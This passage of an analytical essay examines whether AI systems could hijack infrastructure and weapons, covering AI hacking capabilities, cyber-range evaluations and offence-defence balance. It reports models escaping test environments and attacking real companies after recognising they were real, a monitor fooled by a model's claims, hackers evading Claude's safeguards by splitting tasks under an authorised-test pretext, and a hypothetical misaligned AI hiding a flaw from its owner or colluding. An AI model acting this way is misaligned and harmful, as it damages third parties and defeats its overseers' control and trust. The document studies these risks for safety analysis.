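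Power stations and waterworks rarely face jamming, so they gain less from autonomy, and their owners are freer to keep AI away from the controls. The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 takes this approach. It tells operators to keep people responsible for important decisions, test an AI system before connecting it to equipment, and have a safe way of running the plant when the AI fails. It also advises against using large language models for safety decisions. Where an AI only needs to analyse data, the guidance favours sending the data out of the plant without leaving a permanent way back in. An outsider who fooled the AI could still use it to give staff bad advice, but could not use it to open a valve.

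## How well can AI systems already break into computers?

Human teams planned and carried out the attacks on Natanz, the Ukrainian grid and the Polish heating plant. Current AI systems provide the closest evidence of what a superintelligence could do, but their abilities changed so fast during 2026 that results from April were out of date by December.

### A spying campaign that Claude mostly ran

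Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used the company's own model to attack other organisations. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, according to Knutsson's *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*. Claude's safety rules forbid such work, so the hackers divided it into small, innocent-looking steps and told the model it was helping a security team with an authorised test.

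Claude then mapped the victims' networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Major decisions went to a person for approval. Investigators estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only a handful of times. At its busiest, it often sent several requests a second, far more than a human team could.

That percentage measures how much of the work Claude did. Only a small number of the attempts led to a break-in, and Claude sometimes made up login details or mistook public information for secrets. The group was also trying to read data rather than disable or hijack systems. But the campaign suggests that a spy agency can now attack many targets with far fewer skilled hackers, and a shortage of skilled people was one of the things that slowed Sandworm in Ukraine.

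### Thousands of new flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws (zero-days), many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws, according to Anthropic's technical write-up, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

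Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations whose software much of the world depends on, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software. It did this because it expected other AIs to have similar abilities before long, perhaps controlled by people with no commitment to using them safely. Anthropic also committed $100 million in credits to pay for the members' work.

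A count of zero-days overstates an attacker's abilities, because the attacker still needs a working exploit for each flaw and a way to get input to the target. The count also isn't direct evidence about weapons, although keeping their source code secret may not protect them much. Anthropic expected its partners to also use Mythos Preview on compiled programs, the form in which a drone carries its software. An attacker would only need a copy of the compiled software, perhaps from a captured drone or a stolen update.

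Other companies' models soon found new flaws too, including one of the two in PHP. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several zero-days that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. They were in mobile devices and in widely used software, including a database system. Irregular gave few details because some of the flaws may still be present in machines people use.

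### Practice networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test to measure how well AI models can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a cyber range, it has to chain many such steps together in a simulated network. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' capture-the-flag exercises, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed expert-level exercises 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

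AISI also estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months among the best models. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. With a doubling time of *d* months, the length grows each year by a factor of

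2<sup>12/*d*</sup>,

or about 2.8 for the first estimate and 5.9 for the second.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure how good they were. The exact doubling time is uncertain because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI relied on experts' estimates for most of the task times.

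The ranges are closer to a real attack. The table shows AISI's published results for three of them. The models had no human help during the runs.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
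| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a well-defended company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April, so even its failed attempts got a long way. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens. Just reading that many would cost $2,500 at the list price for Project Glasswing's partners, before any discounts. The models' results were still improving as they approached the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably have done better.

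Cooling Tower is the range most relevant to infrastructure because its target is an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed all seven steps in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%. If the rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But the operators of a real plant might notice the first failed attempt and tighten security.

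In Cooling Tower, AISI started the model inside a network that had no operators and none of the people or tools that would defend a real one, and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The result shows that a model can get from an office network to a control system and carry out an attack there when nobody is trying to stop it. Cooling Tower did not test whether an AI could prevent staff from restoring power by hand, as they did within hours in Ukraine.

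### Zero Energy

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's offices, administrators and laboratory have separate user directories. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, its administrator has a special workstation, and software monitors each computer for attacks. AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, and that AISI expected no public model to finish the range in 2026.

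On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. Their only objective was to get the administrator's stored password for the research computers, and they received no hints. They treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its completed runs, which suggests that its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%.

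GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Some news reports gave a time of just over five hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. At $168 each, attacks on 3,000 such networks would cost about half a million dollars, so money would hardly limit a government or a large criminal group, let alone a superintelligence that could steal it.

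One of AISI's caveats is that the testers had switched off the safeguards that stop OpenAI's customers from using the models this way. The result is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user can do today, but this matters less for the takeover argument because a hostile superintelligence would have no such safeguards. The NCSC also expects openly downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, to reach a similar level during 2027.

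The models' starting position is a more serious problem, because a misconfigured router let them contact protected internal servers from the beginning without passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports AISI's admission that the models in effect started as if the network had already been compromised. Zero Energy therefore shows only what the models could do after getting a foothold. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was also turned off, and the machines lacked the latest patches.

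No security team, human or AI, was watching the network to investigate alarms and cut the intruder off, though software automatically blocked some kinds of attack. Suppose a team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each hour. The chance that a run of *t* hours would go unnoticed is then 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>. That is about 11% for GPT-6 Astra's median run, 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's, which took about a third as long, and 76% for the fastest run. The 5% is invented, but at any fixed hourly rate, a faster attacker is more likely to go unnoticed.

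Most real companies rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy's simulated network lacked. They also have careless users and forgotten old machines, which usually make an intruder's work easier. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But he warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation, or get past a capable security team.

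AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better setup or a larger budget might improve them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open test networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides some separate evidence that AI systems can break into computers. It found that leading models could exploit real flaws in websites, move through internal networks and alter their attack programs to get past a computer's defences, though they completed only a fraction of the tasks.

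### Real companies, by mistake

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins at outside companies that had happened during tests like these. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases found by the end of July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but not which systems were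 off limits. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet.

The four cases involved different models and ended differently.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four separate runs it took passwords and reached a database of customer or business records. It recognised each time that the company was real, and it carried on.
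- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour or so before PyPI's own defences removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get into that company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

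The intrusions in Anthropic's July report needed no great skill. Claude got in through weak passwords and other well-known faults, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's case is more technically striking because its models had to find an unknown flaw to get out. That case matters to any owner who relies on software to keep a machine isolated.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude had apparently believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew much of that defence in its September assessment, which concluded that the models had used biased reasoning to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

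The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and added hints that it was on the real internet. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but they were in a simulation and said so, so their lower rate may not hold in the real world. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it kept going in most reruns.

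The models were trying to finish an exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own, working with other copies or hiding their tracks. The incidents were therefore not small takeover attempts, but they are evidence that an AI doesn't need to be hostile to break into other people's machines. One of Anthropic's experimental monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

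AISI reports that it had its own incident in late July, during 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. It had allowed the models to use the internet, so they did not need to escape. In 19 cases, models went beyond what the test permitted. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing. CyberScoop quotes AISI as seeing "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing does not cover this incident, which the company had not yet assessed.

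### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers are using these abilities too, though so far in fairly ordinary ways. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers connect a model to standard hacking tools and let it plan steps, read the results and try again. Some victims lost services or had intruders in their systems. But the flaws were not new, and the tools' only advantages over a competent criminal were speed, persistence and low price.

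In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, took some of its services offline because of a cyberattack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although investigators had not finished their work and the government had not identified the tools. Pensions and benefits went out as normal.

The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) mentions another case with a physical effect. Hacks on software that supermarkets use across Europe affected a number of British meat suppliers, whose fridges warmed up overnight. Nobody has publicly attributed those hacks to an AI, but they show that an attacker can reach machinery through a business program whose users may not think of it as a control system.

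### From an office network to a weapon

By December 2026, AI could find new flaws in widely used software and break into an ordinary company's network without human help. None of these tests or intrusions involved a weapon or a working power grid. The closest, Cooling Tower, was a simulation without defenders. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, but extortion is much easier than taking over a grid and keeping control of it.

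AI systems probably already have enough skill for the easier cases. The Pentagon's testers used factory passwords to get into weapons, and intruders used them to get into the controllers at the Polish heating plant. Claude used equally basic methods against real companies. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a connection to a weapon as badly protected as the ones GAO described, it could very likely get in.

Whether a model could get that network connection in the first place is much harder to judge. AISI gave the models a connection to the target in every range. A missile battery may have no internet connection, and a software flaw like the one OpenAI's models escaped through would not help a model reach a system that isn't connected to a network. Military equipment also runs on unusual hardware, so a model can't download a copy to practise on. But Zero Energy was unfamiliar too, and the models handled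 it by running their own experiments on it.

Keeping control of a machine is a different skill from breaking into it, and these tests barely measured it. Zero Energy's goal was to get one administrator's stored password. Nobody then tried to lock the model out, as the owners of a hijacked drone or a blacked-out power grid would within minutes. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should show how often a model gets through while someone is looking for it. A range that ran for a week after the break-in, and let engineers pull out cables and restore backups, would better test whether a model could keep control long enough for a takeover.

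Armies could run such tests on real weapons, and some may have done so. They would have strong reasons to keep a success secret, since enemies might copy the attack or protect their own weapons against it. The lack of a public example is therefore better evidence about what criminals and companies have done with AI than about what the best military hackers can do with it.

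## Does stronger AI favour attackers or defenders?

Zero Energy's owners could also have used the models that broke into its network to find and fix weaknesses before an intruder came. An AI that finds flaws helps whoever runs it, so its effect on security depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Scholars call this the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. If AI shifts the balance far enough towards defence, then by the time a superintelligence exists, defenders may have fixed the flaws it would need for an attack.

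### When more searching starts to help the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance depends on how much both sides invest. In their model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average that leaves

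*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

as long as neither side finds more than *N*.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. If each side finds 100, the attacker can expect 90 of its flaws to remain usable, because the defender has probably fixed only 10 of them. If each side finds 500, the attacker is left with 250. But if each finds 900, the attacker is left with 90, and if each finds all 1,000, it has none. Equal increases in effort help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

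The attacker also has to find many more flaws as the defender gets close to fixing them all. If the defender has fixed 500 of 1,000 flaws, the attacker must find two to expect one it can use, but if the defender has fixed 990, it must find 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good because invaders can go round it, so the second half adds much more protection than the first.

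The model makes three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds when they relax the first and third. The second is harder to drop, because defenders can find every flaw only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. AI may speed up both. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises an analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to help defenders design safer systems but also to give them more, and more complicated, products to defend.

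Nobody has measured how far along this curve real software is. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, thinks that before AI, attackers and defenders examined only small, mostly separate parts of the code. The low rate of rediscovery that RAND measured fits this. Chauvin expects AI to make searches dense enough to favour defence in the long run, but only after a difficult 2026 and 2027, when owners will be slow to install patches.

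### What one missed flaw in twenty can cost

Even a very good defender can leave an attacker plenty to work with. Suppose that a defender closes 95% of a system's flaws and an attacker independently finds 5%. The chance that a given flaw is both still open and known to the attacker is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Among *n* flaws, the chance that there is at least one like this is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)<sup>*n*</sup>,

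which is about 22% for 100 flaws and 92% for 1,000. The table shows how the result changes if one assumption changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance for each flaw | At least one among 100 | At least one among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 22% | 92% |
| The defender closes 99.5% | 0.00025 | 2.5% | 22% |
| Both sides run the same model, so the attacker finds only 1% of the flaws the defender missed | 0.0005 | 5% | 39% |
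| The attacker has a better model and finds half of the flaws the defender missed | 0.025 | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| The defender finds 95%, but owners have installed only 60% of the fixes | 0.0215 | 89% | Nearly 100% |

The third row shows why Garfinkel and Dafoe think that similar tools would favour the defender. If both sides' models have the same blind spots, the attacker also overlooks most of the flaws that the defender overlooks. A superintelligence would be more like the attacker in the fourth row, unless the defenders also had one.

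Sharing a model helps the defender only once the fixes are in place. Until then, the attacker can use it to find the same flaws on the same day. If both sides find the same 95 flaws out of 100 and owners have installed 60% of the fixes, the attacker knows 38 flaws that still work. The outcome then depends on whether attackers can write exploits faster than owners can install patches. Chauvin expects AI's skill at writing exploits to help mainly attackers.

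A hijacking often requires several flaws. Mythos Preview's browser exploit combined four. With 1,000 flaws and the original percentages, the attacker has about a 24% chance of having at least four usable flaws, and those flaws might not work together. Attackers can also get in without searching for flaws. The intruders at the Polish heating plant used a factory password, which finding bugs in the controller's code would not have changed.

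### A contest between AI agents

*Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. Two teams with identical, deliberately vulnerable computers played 23 matches of 15 minutes each. Each team had two agents running Claude Sonnet 4, one to break into the opponent's machine and one to protect its own. This gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

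The attackers got in 28.3% of the time, while the defenders fixed at least one flaw 54.3% of the time. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. But fixing one flaw may leave others open, and a careless fix can break the service. Only 23.9% of the defenders fixed a flaw and kept everything running, and only 15.2% also kept every intruder out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, so the defenders had no clear lead under these stricter definitions of success.

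The strictest definition of a successful defence is rather unfavourable to defenders. Attackers failed to enter about 72% of the machines, but most of these cases don't count because the defender had fixed nothing or had interrupted a service. With only 46 attempts on each side, the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference.

The defenders started with full control of their own machine, while the attackers had only its network address. Defenders would usually have these advantages in practice. Still, Claude Sonnet 4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and 15 minutes is a short time for attacking or defending. The lead researchers' company, Alias Robotics, makes the software that ran the agents, and the researchers urge defenders to adopt such software.

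The gap between 54.3% and 23.9% is probably the most useful result for anyone running a power station. An AI may find a flaw quickly but write a fix that stops a turbine, which could be the same outcome an attacker wanted.

### What early access has achieved

Within a month of getting early access to Mythos Preview, the members of Project Glasswing had reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*. Outsiders assessed a sample of open-source findings and found that 90.6% were real. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

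These large numbers count flaws found rather than attacks prevented. Anthropic noted that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. Even a false-alarm rate of about one in ten would mean nearly a thousand wrong reports among 10,000, and somebody has to check every report. A company like Mozilla can do that more easily than the PHP Foundation, which has few staff.

In at least one case, a defender's AI has found a software flaw that only attackers knew about. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in the database program SQLite, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. The case is good evidence that a defender's AI can find flaws that attackers are keeping secret, though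 one success doesn't show how many of those flaws remain.

A head start also helps only defenders who can finish repairs before it ends. If defenders get a model three months before attackers have an equally good one, a browser maker can find flaws, write fixes and get them to most users in that time. A utility that shuts down its plant for maintenance once a year would probably still be waiting for the next shutdown to install its fixes.

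### Who gets the defensive AI

Most organisations are less well protected than Google or Mozilla. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that the defender's effort can grow along with the attacker's, so the model describes these organisations poorly.

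Murphy and Stone argue that such organisations have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. If an attempt costs a criminal $10,000 in skilled labour and succeeds one time in ten, the target must be worth more than $100,000 to justify it. At $168 per attempt, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy, a target worth about $1,700 would be enough at the same success rate. Cheaper attacks can therefore turn neglecting security from a reasonable gamble into a bad one, even if the organisation itself hasn't changed.

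Small organisations with inadequate security budgets often include critical infrastructure providers, as Lohn points out in a passage Murphy and Stone quote. A small waterworks might never be profitable enough for criminals to attack, but a superintelligence trying to weaken a country would not need to make a profit, and could attack it along with hundreds of others.

Organisations that do use AI heavily in their defences seem to benefit. Woodward and Rogoyski cite IBM's finding that such organisations save more than $2 million per breach on average. Some of that difference may have other causes, since companies that buy AI for their security teams probably also spend more on other security.

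Access is unequal between countries too, and a government can withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model, and international access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July. A foreign utility that relied on these models for its defence would have lost them without notice.

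Models that anyone can download are harder to withdraw. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. On 41 tasks that involved writing browser exploits, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. An organisation cut off from the leading models could defend itself with Kimi K3 instead, but it would have a weaker tool, and attackers can download the same model.

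### Machines that are hard to patch

In the 2025 essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and two co-authors warned that the balance had long favoured attackers and that AI threatened to tip it completely. They also described a speculative way out. AI would first help human researchers find flaws, then become a routine part of writing software, and finally let organisations repair their own systems without waiting for the maker. The essay adds that patching another company's product would raise doubts about whether the repair is correct and who is liable if it fails. Those doubts would be serious for software that controls a missile or a railway signal.

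By April 2026 Schneier was somewhat more hopeful. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect no permanent advantage for attackers and think defence will probably win eventually, especially where software is easy to patch and check, as in phones and browsers. But they think some networked cars, electrical transformers and old airline systems will get patches too slowly, which may mean a few years of constant hacks.

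The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic about those years, and in *The Coming Hackastrophe*, on Overcoming Bias, he predicts a period when outsiders can easily hack most software. He argues that programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure code but were usually too rushed to do so, and that only the work needed to find the holes has protected their products. Security experts told him that insecure systems are much easier to break than to repair. Replacing them with secure ones would take time even with AI, partly because there is little secure software for an AI to learn from.

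A reader made the fair objection that defenders could also use AI to watch network traffic and block intruders before the code is fixed. In March 2026 Britain's NCSC found that AI attackers were still fairly easy to detect, though the models have improved a lot since then. Hanson says we don't know how vulnerable electricity, cars and traffic lights are.

Operational technology and weapons are likely to be among the last to benefit from better flaw-finding, because their updates come slowly, as the measurements of patch delays showed, and a faulty fix can be dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a control system contains 200 flaws and each fix takes two years to reach the plants that use it. If people find ten flaws a year, about 20 known flaws are unfixed at any time for two decades. If an AI finds all 200 in a month, nearly all of them are unfixed at once for almost two years, and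 then all are fixed. For a phone with the same flaws, whose fixes arrive in a month, the dangerous period lasts only about two months.

Stronger AI therefore makes slow machines less safe before it makes them safer, at least if an attacker has an AI that finds the same flaws. A superintelligence attempting a takeover would have many more ways in if it appeared during those two years than if it appeared before or after them. An owner can shorten the wait by disconnecting the worst machines or putting filters in front of them, but only if the machines can work that way.

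Weapons have an advantage here because programmers rarely add features to a missile after delivery, so its stock of flaws can only shrink, apart from mistakes in the fixes. An army that searched the code thoroughly before production could get close to the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where defenders have the advantage, and stay there. But security tests can come too late for that, as with the B-52's new radar. Armies may also hesitate to give a commercial model access to secret code, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk may make it harder for contractors to use one of the best models. AI might cut the time engineers spend writing and checking a patch from months to days, but someone still has to reach a missile in a depot to install it.

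### Is secure software enough?

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the most ambitious case for defence in a July 2025 essay. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI that only seems loyal gains the trust of its makers and the US government, fills the world with robots, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it passage by passage.

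Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike abilities while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if AI can cure ageing by 2029, it should also be able to secure computers. He expects an attacker who alone has a superhuman tool for finding software flaws to do well for a while. Once such tools are widely available, he expects developers to run them before releasing software and fix the flaws an attacker would have found. Some flaws would remain, because what people want software to do is complicated and makers won't bother with unimportant programs. But Buterin thinks developers could secure the software that keeps people alive.

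Buterin bases part of this argument on an AI-generated survey that shows bugs per thousand lines of code falling over time. This trend is weak evidence, because programs keep growing and the number of bugs matters less than whether an attacker can find one. Buterin also admits to being more optimistic than most security experts. A better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking thousands of times faster than a person, cannot write secure code, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes.

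Kokotajlo's main answer is that secure software would not be enough. Even if France's power grid and networks could withstand superintelligent hackers, France would still have to defeat the AI's military, a huge force of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Kokotajlo accepts that good defences might prevent the AI from winning a quick, total victory, and that there would be more time to develop them if AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario.

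This reply shifts the argument from hijacking to the other ways an AI could get an army. In the scenario, the AI's owners put it in charge and let it build more machines, so it doesn't need to break into them. France's secure grid would still help, because the AI would have to fight for a grid it could otherwise switch off. But France would need weapons as well as good software, and it would have to stop the hostile AI from taking control of those weapons.

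A larger physical fight doesn't necessarily help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their method to missiles fired at a ship. If the attacker fires *A* missiles, the defender fires *D*, and each defending missile has a chance *P* of stopping the one it aims at, the expected number that get through is

*A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>.

With equal numbers of attacking and defending missiles and *P* at 80%, two attacking missiles out of ten get through, or 200 out of 1,000. Doubling the missiles on both sides always doubles the damage, because defenders can't fill the sky with missiles the way they can fix every flaw in a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think very large numbers of defensive drones might eventually favour defence, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

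Buterin also assumes that defenders will have capable AIs they can trust. Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on the exchange, points out that in the scenario the best AIs are all allied and would be designing the defences. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or build a poor version. A misaligned AI asked to search a missile's code could report 199 flaws and keep the 200th for itself, and the owner would think the search had gone very well.

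Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, thinks this would be risky for the AI. Human experts could compare the AI's list with their own list of the 50 most promising defences, and a conspicuous omission would look suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what an omission meant. He argues that AI companies already neglect reforms that outside experts would rank near the top, and nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions.

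Davidson's check seems more practical for flaws in software than for strategy. An owner can plant known flaws in a program and see whether the AI reports them, or give the same code to several AIs from different makers. A clever AI might recognise the planted flaws and report only those. Lukas Finnveden, another Forethought author, warns in the same discussion that several misaligned AIs might also collude. Davidson replies that any one of them might gain more by betraying the others to humans. Finnveden answers that people might not be able to judge the accusation, or might not offer a large enough reward.

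The disagreement is about whether anyone will have a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the best one. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he thinks making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson thinks even a six-month gap is tolerable, because large physical projects take years and the leader could not quickly build an army. Defenders would also need to trust an AI less if they could check its work, for example by asking for a machine-checked proof along with the code.

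## Can weapons and infrastructure be built so that they cannot be hijacked?

An owner can use code from an untrusted AI more safely if the code comes with a proof that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. A separate, much simpler program checks every step of the proof, so the owner doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. This method, called formal verification, can rule out some kinds of hijacking for every possible input. But every proof depends on assumptions, and a superintelligence would look for a false one.

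### What a proof covers

The hypothetical drone's flight computer reserved 64 bytes for each message and never checked the length. Suppose a programmer changes the code so that it copies only min(*n*, 64) bytes of a message *n* bytes long. Since

min(*n*, 64) ≤ 64

for every *n*, no message can spill into the neighbouring memory. That one line covers more messages than anyone could ever test. Proofs about real programs need vast numbers of such steps, which is why a computer checks them. The line doesn't show that a message came from the drone's owner, though. That would take another proof, and somebody would first have to put the requirement into the specification.

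The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines. A kernel decides which programs may use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that seL4's code always behaves as specified. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, this rules out buffer overflows (the drone's flaw), memory leaks, arithmetic overflows and several other common errors. They also proved that a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data unless the system's access rules allow it. The second proof is probably more useful against hijackers, because engineers can run old, flawed software beside critical software and still stop a break-in from spreading.

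seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The hardware must work as the mathematical model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proofs leave out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel and, on ARM processors, about 340 lines of hand-written machine instructions. They also assume that no other device, such as a network card with direct access to memory, overwrites the kernel. And they don't exclude leaks through timing, where an intruder works out a secret from how long an operation takes. If the secret were a signing key, the intruder could then forge orders. Experts can examine a short list like this much more thoroughly than a whole operating system, but seL4's developers caution that not every processor and configuration has all the proofs.

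### A helicopter with an intruder on board

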